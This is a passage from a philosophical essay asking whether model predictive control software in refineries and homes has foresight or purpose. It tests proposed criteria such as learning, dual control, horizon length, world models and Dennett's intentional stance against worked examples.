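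If a controller also repaired or replaced its own parts, and would fall apart if it stopped, its activity would no longer serve only its users. A bad prediction could destroy it, so on the survival view some outcomes would be bad for it. Its ends could also conflict with those of the occupants, for example if a very cold night left too little power to both heat the bedrooms and run the controller. On an organizational account, there would then be fair reason to credit it with purposes of its own, though someone who thinks purposes require feelings would remain unconvinced. The controller's predictions would hardly change, since it would use the same model of the room with a few extra quantities for its battery and parts, and that is a good reason not to make purpose a condition of foresight.

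In industry, engineers prefer a controller that stops when it can't do its job over one that protects its own operation. Darby and colleagues say that MPC controllers commonly include logic that switches them off if they can't balance a quantity such as the level in a tank.

### Software, refinery or firm

So far "the controller" has meant the computer and its program, but the purpose or the foresight could also belong to the refinery or the firm that owns it. Chrisley's condition for foresight, or at least for anticipation, is that a system's anticipations must be part of that system. He takes this from Rosen's description of the predictive model as a subsystem. The condition excludes both the distillation column on its own, because the predictions about it are in a separate computer, and a single-loop controller that only receives a setpoint from MPC.

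The condition doesn't exclude larger systems, because if the computer contains the predictions, so do the refinery and the firm that the computer is part of. It is more useful for sorting predictions by the system they belong to. Suppose the planners expect a cold winter and want more diesel. By the time their decision reaches the MPC controller, it may be just a higher flow limit that an operator has typed in. The controller predicts how the column will respond over the next two hours, but has no representation of winter. The anticipation of the winter therefore belongs to the firm, or to its planning department, and the anticipation of the column's temperature belongs to the software.

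Chrisley also suggests that a system is a region of relatively dense activity, separated from other such regions by a less active perimeter that inputs and outputs cross. A computer fits this description well, because even the largest controller in Qin and Badgwell's survey exchanges fewer than a thousand measurements and settings with the plant in each round, while far more goes on inside it. But a refinery is also a dense region, connected to the outside by a few pipelines, cables and roads, so this criterion gives several boundaries, one inside another.

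Abel and colleagues conclude from this sort of difficulty that having a boundary depends on a frame of reference. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. In a learning program built on a neural network, the agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers, and quantities such as its best strategy may change with the choice. They admit that boundaries may be a special case, because drawing a different one means asking about a different system. That seems right, and it makes the dependence fairly harmless. The weight of a suitcase also depends on whether we include its contents, but that doesn't make weight arbitrary.

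Another of their conditions is that a system must be the source of its own actions, and the choice of boundary does affect whether a system meets it. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its fall, while a bird is the source of its wingbeats. When an operator raises a limit and the MPC software opens a valve in response, the software is a little like the wall. When it opens the valve to counteract a disturbance that nobody in the control room has noticed, it is more like the bird. If we draw the boundary around the refinery and its staff, both actions come from inside the system.

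One might object that a firm can't anticipate what none of its employees knows. At three in the morning, perhaps nobody at the refinery knows what the column's temperature will be at four, although the software has computed it. Riegler's *Whose Anticipations?* addresses a different question, whether people make their own anticipations consciously. He relies partly on Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which people bent a finger whenever they liked and reported when they had decided to. A brain signal began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the reported decision came only 200 milliseconds before it. Riegler concludes that unconscious processes produce our anticipations and that consciousness at most selects among them.

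Libet's results support this only weakly, since bending a finger at random involves little anticipation, and Riegler acknowledges vehement criticism of the experiments. Riegler's tennis example is better. Expert players judge where the ball will go from the opponent's posture, before the racket hits it and without time to think. We credit them with anticipation even though they couldn't say how it came about. By the same standard, a firm could anticipate something that only its software has computed. If the operators look at the predicted values on a screen, as Forbes and colleagues recommend, they anticipate it too.

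| Boundary | Predictions inside it | Can it change its targets? | Does it maintain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MPC software | How one unit will respond over the next hours | Only within limits that people set | Hardly at all |
| The refinery with its staff | Also how the production schedule will work out | Partly | Largely, with the firm's money |
| The firm | Also what customers will buy in the coming season | Yes | Yes, while it stays in business |

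Foresight and purpose may therefore belong to different systems. The software is the smallest system that contains the prediction of the column's temperature and uses it to choose an action. The firm is probably the smallest one that sets its own targets and pays for its own upkeep, if it has purposes at all beyond those of its owners and staff. A navigator and a shipowner divide the work in the same way, although the navigator, unlike the software, also has purposes outside the job.

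López-Díaz and Gershenson explain that, on the organizational account in contemporary biology, a component is functional if it helps maintain the organization that makes its own activity possible. A refinery's MPC controller helps the firm earn money, and some of that money pays the engineers who keep the controller working. This gives the controller roughly the status of an organ such as the heart, which has a function in the body but no purposes of its own. The comparison is loose, because a body grows its heart, whereas a firm usually buys its controller from a vendor.

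## Stricter criteria for foresight and what they exclude

Someone who wants to deny foresight to a refinery's control software can say that acting on a model's predictions isn't enough. Foresight would then take something more, such as learning, an allowance for uncertainty or a longer view of the future. (The demand that a system's ends be its own is a condition on purpose, not on foresight.)

Any condition added to the definition of foresight has to pass two tests. The first is that no existing controller meets it. A condition that some controller already meets doesn't separate machines from minds, though it may still exclude an ordinary refinery controller. The second is that every person or animal that plainly has foresight meets it, since foresight can't require something they lack. These plain cases should include everyday acts, such as taking an umbrella because the sky is dark, because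 a definition that fits only expert planners would be too narrow.

### A model the system has learned

People learn how the world works, and some controllers also learn, although engineers give them their models. In *adaptive* MPC, the software keeps adjusting its model to new measurements while it runs the plant, as the heating software does when it refits its model every hour. Even a refinery controller's fixed model comes from recordings of the plant.

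Requiring that the system still be learning seems too strict. Suppose the heating software refits its model for a month and an engineer then turns the refitting off. The next morning it makes nearly the same predictions and heats the house in nearly the same way, so it would be odd if its foresight had ended overnight. People also plan without learning anything, for instance when they buy food for tomorrow's dinner.

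Another possible criterion is that the system must do the learning itself. This would exclude a controller whose finished model an engineer copied from an identical house next door. But a sailor in an unfamiliar harbor can use a tide table that somebody else worked out to foresee that the boat will be aground at four. One could reply that the sailor learns by reading the table, but then it is hard to see why loading the model file doesn't also count as learning.

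A system can use a good model to look ahead wherever the model came from. Learning is one way to get a model and keep it accurate, so it affects how long foresight stays reliable. In animals, learning is also evidence that a behavior is not instinctive.

### More than one possible future

*Stochastic MPC* uses probabilities to minimize the expected cost across possible futures, rather than planning for a single forecast. One form of it, *scenario MPC*, uses a limited number of possible courses of events, arranged as a tree. Each branch has its own later inputs, but all branches share the first input because the controller has to apply it before it can determine which branch it is on.

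In the two-step room, a controller that prepared separately for cold and mild weather did the same as one that used the average forecast. This changes when the heater has limits. Suppose the second step is equally likely to bring a loss of four degrees or no loss, and the heater can deliver at most 1 per step and can't cool. A controller that plans for the average loss of two degrees heats by 0.4 at the first step. A scenario controller heats by 0.5, because the heater is too weak to make up for a late start if the cold comes. This lowers the expected cost slightly, from 4.28 to 4.25.

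So existing controllers can weigh uncertain futures, and the condition also excludes too much. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf dropped a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so that it could fall out of either exit. Many four-year-olds held a hand under each exit, while two-year-olds and apes usually covered only one. Neglecting the other exit is a shortcoming in their foresight, but a child who holds out a hand before the reward drops surely has some. Adults also often prepare for only one future, for example when they leave for the station assuming the train will run.

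### Allowing for what one will know later

The scenario controller's plan takes into account that tomorrow's measurement will show whether the cold has come. A standard MPC controller's plan does not, although the controller will measure and plan again tomorrow. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, distinguish *feedback* control, which uses the measurements made so far, from *closed-loop* control, which also takes account of measurements still to come. Engineers often use the two terms interchangeably, but by Bar-Shalom and Tse's definitions standard MPC is only feedback control.

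Future measurements matter most when the controller can influence how informative they are. An input both changes the plant and reveals something about how the plant responds. In papers from 1960 and 1961, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum used the term *dual control* for control that takes both effects into account. Klenske and Hennig (2015) explain in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that adaptive control considers only past observations, so it learns only passively.

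Suppose there is an even chance that an installer connected a heat pump's reversing valve the wrong way round. Each unit of positive input warms the room by one degree if the valve is connected correctly and cools it by one degree if it is not. The room is at the setpoint and, as on the cold night, will lose four degrees at the second step. The thermometer registers only changes of half a degree or more.

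A controller that uses the average effect of its input leaves the heat pump off, because that average is zero. A controller that accounts for both possibilities but commits to a fixed plan does the same, since any input is as likely to do harm as good. With the heat pump off, the thermometer readings provide no information about the valve, so the controller has nothing new to use at the second step. The room ends up four degrees too cold, at a cost of 16.

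A dual controller applies 0.5 at the first step, although the room is already at the right temperature. If the room warms, the valve is connected correctly, and the controller heats by 1.75 at the second step, for a total cost of 6.625. If the room cools, the controller reverses its next input, and the total cost is 10.625. The average is about 8.6.

| Controller | First input | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
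| Goes by the average effect | 0 | 16 |
| Plans as if it will know the wiring by the second step, whatever it does | 0 | 16, though its plan predicts 8 |
| Dual control | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Already has the right wiring in its model | 0.8 | 6.4 |

The controller in the second row shows why allowing for later knowledge isn't enough. Scenario controllers often assume that the uncertainty will be resolved by the next step. That is reasonable for the weather, but nobody can discover a reversed valve without using the heat pump.

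Caution can make this worse. Klenske and Hennig give the best input for a controller with a one-step horizon that is unsure how strongly its input acts. Applied to a room five degrees too cold, with equal weights and an estimated effect of one degree per unit, the formula is

$$u = \frac{5}{2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the estimate. With no uncertainty the controller applies 2.5, with a variance of 3 it applies 1, and with a variance of 8 only 0.5. Small inputs reveal little, so the uncertainty persists and the inputs stay small. Control engineers call this the *turn-off phenomenon*. A one-step controller never tests the plant on purpose, because the information would arrive too late for it to use. Dual control needs a horizon of at least two steps.

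Bar-Shalom and Tse compared several methods on a simulated system much like this one, with two steps and an unknown input effect. When the effect was zero on average, four other methods applied no input, and their average cost was 24.1. Their approximate version of dual control applied an input of 2.4 and reduced the cost to 18.7. The best first input, which they found by simulation, was 1.67, with a cost of 17.6. In the other six cases, a cautious method that did not plan to learn did slightly better than theirs. The controller had reason to act anyway in those cases, and the action revealed the effect by accident.

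Later work has produced controllers that are closer to practical use. *Dual Stochastic MPC for Systems with Parametric and Structural Uncertainty* (Arcari, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) simulates an aircraft that has to change altitude by 50 meters. An earlier fault has reduced the effect of its elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, by 75%. The controller plans with a scenario tree that covers both a healthy and a faulty elevator and includes what the controller would learn on each branch. It plans four seconds ahead, in 20 steps of 0.2 seconds.

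For the first 20 steps after the fault, nothing required the elevator to work well. As soon as the altitude change came within the horizon, the controller moved the elevator vigorously, and within one step the estimated probability that the elevator was healthy fell to 5%, the lowest value the program allowed. The aircraft could then start its maneuver early. An ordinary adaptive controller with the same two possibilities in its model didn't move the elevator enough in advance, responded late, and reached the elevator's limits.

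The timing of exploratory inputs matters for the question of foresight. Many dual controllers explore because an extra term in the objective function rewards it. According to *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020), such methods may keep testing too much after most of the uncertainty has gone, and reducing uncertainty doesn't always improve control. Such a controller moves the valve because its objective function rewards movement. It resembles the heat anticipator, whose designers built in a behavior that is usually useful. In the method of Arcari and colleagues, by contrast, the controller chooses a test by predicting how the result will be useful.

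This condition captures behavior that people recognize as foresight, such as phoning a shop before driving there. A controller can meet it, at least in simulation, and engineers are still developing the method, as the title of *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) indicates. Klenske and Hennig report that the exact solution cannot be computed in most cases, so engineers have to approximate it. A criterion that required optimal dual control would exclude people as well.

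Even the approximate version of this criterion excludes too much. Someone who works out the next ten moves of a sliding-tile puzzle is showing foresight, but has nothing to find out because all the tiles are in view. A weaker criterion could require only the *ability* to act to gain information, but a jay that stored food for a morning when it would be hungry would be showing foresight even if it never investigated anything. Planning to learn is one kind of foresight, concerned with one's own future knowledge.

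### A model that reaches far enough

Another proposal is that a refinery controller lacks foresight because it doesn't look far enough ahead. How far ahead a system looks is central to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account of minds, although he treats it as a mark of agency and consciousness rather than of foresight. In *Am I Self-Conscious?*, Friston (2018) starts from the fact that living things keep returning to a limited range of states. A fish, for example, is usually in water. He calls a state *surprising* if it is improbable for that kind of system, so staying alive means avoiding surprise. He describes this as a form of inference, but on that description even a virus makes inferences, and he doesn't want to call a virus conscious.

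He thinks the virus lacks a model with *temporal thickness*. The consequences of an action come after it, so a system can infer them only if its model covers the future. A system with a thick model can simulate several futures under different actions and choose the action with the least surprising outcome. This requirement also excludes evolution, which selects among organisms as they live and die, not among possibilities within one system.

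A model predictive controller comes close to this description. If we give each predicted course of events a probability proportional to $e^{-J}$, where $J$ is its cost, then the course with the lowest cost is also the least surprising. The match is incomplete for a standard controller, which never acts to reduce uncertainty. In Friston's account, minimizing expected surprise includes such actions, as when someone turns on the light in a dark room, and a dual controller takes them too.

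Friston doesn't say how thick a model must be. A minimum horizon of one day would admit the Indiana heating controller and exclude the refinery controller, whose horizon is two hours. But any minimum that excludes the refinery controller also excludes a cat chasing a mouse and a tennis player returning a serve, since both look ahead by about a second. A minimum of one second would admit the refinery controller and the simulated aircraft, whose horizon is four seconds.

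We could instead compare the horizon with how long the effects of an action last. The refinery controller does very well on this measure, since its horizon covers the column's whole response. People who take out a mortgage or have children do much worse. Friston also suggests looking at how long a system takes to return to the same state. He goes to midnight mass every Christmas, for example, while a virus has no yearly routine. But even a heating system run by an ordinary thermostat returns to the same state every January.

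Reach could also come in degrees. *‘Seeing the Dark’* ties the degree of consciousness to how far ahead a system plans, and distinguishes this from *hierarchical depth*, in which higher levels of a model track slower changes. In a refinery, the planning department works in weeks and the valves move every second, but the slower layers don't make the MPC software plan further ahead. Even a longer horizon may hardly change what the software does, as in the two-step room.

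Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, put the emphasis on what a system does with its model. They imagine three versions of a creature resembling a bacterium:

- The simplest version swims on while food is getting more plentiful and turns at random when it isn't. It has no information about anything but the present.
- A version with an internal clock slows its metabolism before the cold of night arrives, even on an unusually warm evening. A programmable thermostat that starts warming the house at six every morning is similar.
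- The most complex version works out what would happen if it acted in various ways, and under various hypotheses about its surroundings. It can also act to find out which hypothesis is true.

Corcoran and colleagues count the creature that considers alternatives as cognitive, but not the one with the clock. They call considering alternatives *counterfactual inference* and require it to be detached from the present, as when a cyclist considers what to do about a puncture before having one. A standard MPC controller computes the consequences of possible actions, but only under one hypothesis and always starting from the latest measurements. Explicit MPC is far more detached, because its designers' program computes the answers for every possible state in advance, but the controller itself only looks them up.

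This criterion sets no minimum horizon, so it doesn't exclude the cat for looking only a second ahead. It is less clear which animals meet it. Corcoran and colleagues cite evidence of such abilities in rodents, corvids and primates. For corvids, they rely on the raven and jay experiments, though Lind's simulations weaken the evidence from the ravens. They also warn that complicated behavior doesn't always show complex inference, and they would count bacteria as meeting the criterion if experiments showed that they sought out information to plan their movements.

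### Constructing one's own future states

The mathematician Daniel Dubois, who extended Rosen's work, proposes a more radical distinction. He calls anticipation *weak* if it relies on a model's predictions and *strong* if the system constructs its own future states. Anticipation as Rosen defines it would then be only weak, and so would the controller's.

Dubois expresses the idea with equations. In an ordinary *recursive* equation, the next state depends on the present one. In an *incursive* equation, it also depends on itself. Surprisingly, the controller's plan has this form. For the two-step room without disturbances, setting the derivatives of the cost to zero gives

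$$u_0 = -(x_1 + x_2), \qquad u_1 = -x_2$$

so the input now is the sum of the later errors with the sign reversed. In case A, the later errors are −2 and −1, and the input is 3. Since $x_1 = x_0 + u_0$, it follows that

$$x_1 = x_0 - x_1 - x_2$$

The next error appears on both sides of the equation, along with an even later one, so the present action seems to depend on states that don't exist yet.

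The apparent dependence on future errors disappears when we solve the equations, which gives $x_1 = 0.4\,x_0$, an ordinary recursive rule. The errors in the real room don't satisfy the incursive equation either. Because the controller plans again, the actual errors are −2 and −0.8, which sum to −2.8, but the first input was 3. The input depends on the errors that the controller computed, not on those that later occur.

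Strong anticipation is hard to find if it means more than a way of writing equations. In *Hyperincursive Cogitata and Incursive Cogitantes*, Leydesdorff (2011) describes *hyperincursive* systems as those that develop only with reference to their future states. He argues that they can exist only in the realm of thought, not in physical matter. His example is scholarly discourse, in which shared expectations change what scholars do next. Individual people take part in such a system but are not themselves hyperincursive. Requiring foresight to be hyperincursive would therefore exclude both the person with the umbrella and the refinery.

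Leydesdorff also describes strongly anticipatory systems more loosely, as systems that use models of themselves for their further development. The controller that charges its battery so that it can keep heating would arguably qualify. But someone who moves a picnic because they expect rain needs to predict the weather, and needs only a minimal model of themselves.

### One model for many goals

Perhaps foresight requires a model broad enough to serve many goals. A refinery controller's model covers one part of the plant, whereas a person can use the same knowledge to plan a meal or a journey. Machine-learning researchers call such a broad model a *world model* when a system learns it from experience and uses it to predict the effects of its actions. Some robots already use MPC to plan with world models.

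TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang introduced in 2023, learns a compressed description of its surroundings and predicts how that description will change. One version could perform 80 simulated tasks with various robot bodies. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of how well things will go after that, so it combines planning with stored values. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta released in 2025, learned first from internet videos and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the system searches for arm movements that would bring the scene closer to that picture. Like a refinery controller, it makes the first movement and then plans again.

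*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system in which simulated people go about daily life in three-dimensional scenes, with goals given in words. A language model proposes several actions that might serve the current goal, predicts what would follow from each and scores the predicted outcomes from 0 to 10. Like MPC, the system simulates outcomes, takes one action and then plans again, but it isn't MPC in the usual sense because it doesn't numerically optimize a sequence of inputs.

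The simulated people also have habits, drawn from a collection of 571, which particular situations trigger. The program combines the two influences in a weighted sum:

$$U = w_G\,Q + (1 - w_G)\,H$$

$Q$ is the score of the predicted outcome, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $H$ is the strength of the habit, and $w_G$ gets smaller under stress. Suppose a planned action has a $Q$ of 0.9 and no habit behind it, while a habitual one has a $Q$ of 0.2 and a habit strength of 0.6. With $w_G$ at 0.7, the planned action scores higher, 0.63 to 0.32. With $w_G$ at 0.3, the habitual action scores higher, 0.48 to 0.27, although the program still predicts a worse outcome from it. People also act on habit when they predict a worse outcome, which suggests that foresight doesn't require always acting on one's predictions.

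Bao and colleagues evaluated how human the behavior seemed, partly with 94 human participants. This doesn't show how accurate the predictions were. A language model can generate a prediction about almost any action and still be wrong, whereas the list of numbers in a refinery controller predicts one column well. If foresight depends at all on accuracy, a broad model isn't always better than a narrow one.

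It is also unclear how to count goals. A refinery controller can pursue any combination of setpoints within its limits, which gives it a great many goals, all of the same kind. Breadth is a large part of what we mean by intelligence, so it seems better to say that a narrow planner has limited intelligence than to say that it isn't looking ahead. The same applies to the jay that can plan only its breakfast.

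### Combining the conditions

| Proposed condition | A controller that meets it | A case it wrongly excludes | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has learned its model | Heating software that refits its model every hour | A sailor with a tide table, unless reading it counts as learning | Learning |
| It weighs uncertain futures | Scenario MPC | A two-year-old who covers one exit of the tube | The quality of foresight |
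| It allows for its own later knowledge | The simulated aircraft controller of Arcari and colleagues | Someone planning moves in a sliding-tile puzzle | Foresight about knowledge |
| It looks at least a day ahead | The Indiana heating controller | A tennis player, a cat chasing a mouse | The reach of foresight |
| It constructs its own future states | None, in the strict sense | Probably every person and animal | Theories of causation and society |
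| Its model serves many kinds of goals | TD-MPC2 | A jay that can plan only its breakfast | Intelligence |

No single condition passes both tests. Requiring all six would exclude every existing controller, but it would also exclude every case in the third column, because a system would be excluded for failing even one condition that isn't really necessary for foresight.

A looser combination avoids this. A system could count as having foresight if it meets *enough* of the conditions, much as a doctor may diagnose a disease from any four of seven symptoms, but it is hard to choose the number. The jay may have learned where it goes hungry and planned for the next morning, which would meet two conditions. The aircraft controller meets three, because it updates its model, weighs two possible states of the elevator and plans to learn which is real. Any threshold low enough to include the jay would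 therefore include the aircraft controller. Doctors can also check symptoms against an underlying cause, such as an infection, but nobody has proposed an underlying cause of foresight that the conditions indicate.

The account by Corcoran and colleagues is the best candidate for a principled combination of criteria. Considering alternative actions, considering alternative hypotheses and acting to choose between those hypotheses all help an organism cope with an uncertain environment, and the later abilities build on the earlier ones. Corcoran and colleagues did not draw up this list to exclude refineries, but it does exclude the standard refinery controller, which uses only one hypothesis.

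But the aircraft controller has all three abilities. It plans for both a healthy and a faulty elevator, and it moves the elevator to find out which it has. Corcoran and colleagues limit their claim to biological systems, yet they describe their criterion as functional and computational, so the limit doesn't help explain why the three abilities matter. The criterion might also exclude some living things, such as the two-year-old and the apes at the forked tube, because they seemed to prepare for only one outcome.

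Suppose a refinery replaced its controller with one of this kind, which occasionally nudged a valve before a change of crude oil to check whether the valve was sticking. Anyone who defined foresight by the three abilities would have to accept that the new controller has it. They could add another condition, but if their only reason was that the refinery now qualified, they would be using the list to exclude refineries after all.

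## The case for granting the controller a minimal foresight

If every condition that rules out foresight in the refinery controller also rules it out in a cat or a child, it may be simpler to grant that the controller has foresight, though very little, covering some temperatures and pressures over a couple of hours. This view sounds absurd at first. It also needs a lower limit, because any standard that includes the controller may also include a thermostat.

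### A thermostat with three beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy defended modest claims of this kind about machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he called it *legitimate* to say that a machine has a belief if this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

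McCarthy attributed only three beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. He also gave it the goal of keeping the room OK, but no beliefs about anything else, such as the weather. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy.

Under his definition, we ascribe a whole set of beliefs to the machine and judge that set by more than the machine's behavior. The beliefs should change sensibly as information comes in, be fairly consistent, and make the machine's actions reasonable given its goals. If two sets account equally well for the machine's outputs and for the changes in its internal state, the smaller set is better, so a stone gets no beliefs.

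McCarthy didn't apply this rule to foresight, but it sets a lower limit. Some old thermostats have a heat anticipator, a small heater that makes them switch off early. We can explain this by saying that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is already warm, without adding that it expects the furnace's leftover heat to warm the room. McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) gives the example of telling a child that a candle under a thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. The heat anticipator works like a built-in candle, so the thermostat has a false belief about the present and none about the future.

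A colder forecast changes the temperatures stored in the planning controller's plan. A belief such as "the room will be at 19.5 °C at midnight if the heating follows the plan" accounts for this change, which a belief about the room's present temperature cannot do. The table stores no predicted room temperatures, so its smallest set of beliefs contains the present temperature and the forecast, but nothing about how warm the room will be. By McCarthy's rule, the planner has a little foresight and the table has none, even if they always heat alike.

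### Predicting the controller as a rational agent

The table does better on Dennett's test. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can take the *physical stance* and work from its materials and the laws of physics. We can take the *design stance* and assume that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. Or we can take the *intentional stance*, where we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett claims that anything we can predict reliably and extensively in this last way really has beliefs, because there is nothing more to having them.

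One of his examples is a chess computer that won't take your knight because it knows of a line of play that would lead to the loss of its rook. This explanation refers to a future loss, as one for early heating would. He also considers a lectern that "wants" to stay at the center of the civilized world and "believes" it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we knew that anyway, so the lectern doesn't qualify.

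On Dennett's view, the table and the planner have the same expectations because they are equally predictable. He wouldn't expect a sharp boundary in any case. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his essay, quotes his remark that there is "no magic moment" in the transition from a simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world.

Along the way, the system comes to fit one particular environment more closely. The same thermostat mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" is barely about heat. The largest controller in Qin and Badgwell's survey, at an olefins plant, could need up to about 170,000 response curves. If somebody connected it to a different plant, its predictions would go wrong almost immediately. Its internal states are therefore about that olefins plant in a stronger sense than a thermostat's state is about a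 room.

### When "it expects" is the shortest explanation

Suppose the temperature in a distillation column is steady and well below its upper limit, and the controller starts to cut the steam. If an operator asks why, an engineer can answer that the controller expects the temperature to hit the limit in an hour because the feed has changed. Explaining the actual calculation would take far longer. With ten planned moves for each of 283 inputs, the largest controller would choose 2,830 numbers in every round. For a thermostat, however, the mechanical explanation "the metal strip bent and opened the switch" is as short as "it believes the room is warm enough", and more informative.

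The short explanation also has to be correct, which we can test by changing the heater's limit. On the cold night, limiting the heater to 1 per step raised the first input from 0.8 to 1. We might say the controller expects the heater to be too weak when the cold arrives. If so, a stronger heater should remove the extra heating. With a limit of 2, the first input does return to 0.8. Someone who knew only the explanation could have predicted that the input would fall, though not the exact number. Dennett makes a similar point about chess, where treating the opponent as rational often narrows the likely moves to half a dozen rather than to one.

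Talk of a controller's beliefs can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, he asked whether one thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold upstairs or another mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; the controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Someone whose predictive controller heats on a mild evening can similarly ask whether it has a wrong reading, a wrong forecast or a wrong idea of what the heater can do.

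Research on how operators explain a predictive controller's moves is hard to find. Forbes and colleagues warn that operators switch off a controller whose moves make no sense to them, and they advise displaying its predictions. This suggests that people need the predictions to follow what the controller does. Dennett suspects that even the cleverest engineers can't keep a clear picture of a remote-controlled space probe without talking about what it wants and believes, but he offers no data. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot. The manufacturer apparently expected this wording to help customers, which is some evidence that such language is useful, though it doesn't show that refinery operators need it.

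We don't have to say "expects" to be brief. The engineer could have said, "The model predicts that the temperature will hit the limit in an hour," which is equally short and belongs to the design stance. The argument from brevity does show that a short, correct explanation has to mention the future temperature.

Whether "expects" is also legitimate depends on how much of what it tells us about a person is also true of the controller. If an operator expects the temperature to hit the limit, we can infer that she will try to prevent this, that she will notice if she was wrong, and that she could warn a colleague or change her other plans. The controller does the first, and its bias correction does something like the second, but it can't do the rest unless somebody programs it to. The word is therefore partly legitimate, and a careful speaker would state its limits, much as McCarthy did with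 Waterloo, by adding that the controller's expectations cover only the next two hours.

### Ladders and separate scores

We could use a scale to decide how much foresight to grant the controller. Michael Tomasello's book *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) describes four kinds of agent. *Goal-directed agents*, such as lizards, pursue goals and adjust to the results. *Intentional agents*, such as squirrels, also imagine possible actions and their outcomes before choosing. *Rational agents*, such as great apes, can also reflect on their own decisions. *Socially normative agents*, meaning humans, form goals together and hold one another to shared standards.

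The controller chooses among possible plans by their predicted outcomes, which puts it level with the squirrel. In other respects it ranks well below the lizard, which has to find its own food and decide when to flee. A single ladder of abilities works for animals because the later abilities evolved on top of the earlier ones. Engineers can build a higher ability without most of the lower ones, so it is better to give machines a separate score for each ability.

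Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes five elements and requires an agent to have at least some of each.

| Element | What it contributes | What a heating controller has |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A view of the present situation | Thermometer readings and a forecast |
| Intent | Standing commitments | A setpoint |
| Affective-conative inference | A judgment of what matters now, and why | Fixed weights |
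| Constraint | Limits on what the system may do | Limits on inputs and temperatures |
| Feedback | Revision in light of what happened | New measurements in every round |

A thermostat falls below Ferreira's minimum for agency. The MPC controller is a borderline case, and whether it qualifies depends on its penalty weights. When it can't respect two soft limits at once, it mostly relaxes the one with the smaller weight. An engineer chose those weights months earlier, so what looks like the controller's judgment about what matters was the engineer's. Ferreira also considers whether a system can decide if the situation calls for action at all, and the controller can't, because a clock starts each of its rounds. Neither shortcoming affects its predictions, so a system could fail this test of agency and still have foresight.

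*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) scores foresight separately from purpose, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which reproduces some of the scoring levels, says a system gets zero for purpose if it represents no goal and only reacts. Another scale runs from systems that act only when prompted to systems that direct themselves in many contexts. The controller would get more than zero for purpose, since it stores a setpoint, and very little for self-direction. The test would have to be adapted for the controller, because parts of it examine how a system behaves over several turns of an exchange. But separate scores allow the controller some credit for foresight and almost none for volition.

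### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. To do this, they imagine a range of agents with that goal, from one that chooses at random to one that always makes the best choice. Each is as random as it can be at its level of success. For a single decision with $n$ options, the score is

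$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p_\beta(\text{choice}) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $p_\beta$ gives each option a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$. $U$ is how well the option serves the goal, and $\beta$ is how competently the imagined agent pursues it. The expectation is an average over the system's actual choices.

The paper's example is a mouse that smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The imagined agent that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probabilities this agent gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, the average is ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

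We can do the same for the cold night. Suppose the heater is either off or supplies one unit at the first step. Half the time the forecast is cold, with a loss of four degrees at the second step, and half the time it is mild, with no loss. The heater can't cool, and the second input is always the best one available. When the forecast is cold, heating at once gives a total cost of 6.5, compared with 8 for waiting. When it is mild, heating at once gives a total cost of 3, compared with 0 for waiting. The planning controller therefore heats at once when the forecast is cold and waits when it is mild.

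| Controller | Score if the goal is a low cost over both steps | Score if the goal is a low cost in the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | 0.69 | 0 |
| Looks up the same answers in a table | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always waits for the cold to arrive | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Someone who assumed that the planning controller optimized only the first step would predict its choices no better than a coin toss. The measure therefore detects that the controller heats now to achieve a later temperature. The measure can't distinguish the planner from the table, because the score depends only on which choices a system makes in which situations.

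Raw scores are a poor way to compare different machines because the highest possible score for one decision depends on the number of options, $n$. That maximum is $\ln n$, which is 0.69 for an on-off switch and 4.6 for a valve with 100 positions, so a finer valve can raise the score without any better planning. In the basic version of the measure, a controller that reliably does the worst thing for a goal also gets the highest score, because doing the worst thing by accident is just as unlikely as doing the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative.

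The score is also zero for any goal the system can't affect. If an operator disconnected the controller from the valves but left it running, it would still predict temperatures but score zero. Kagan and colleagues argue similarly that a person's brain keeps its capacity for agency when the body can't carry out what the person intends.

### Searle's objection

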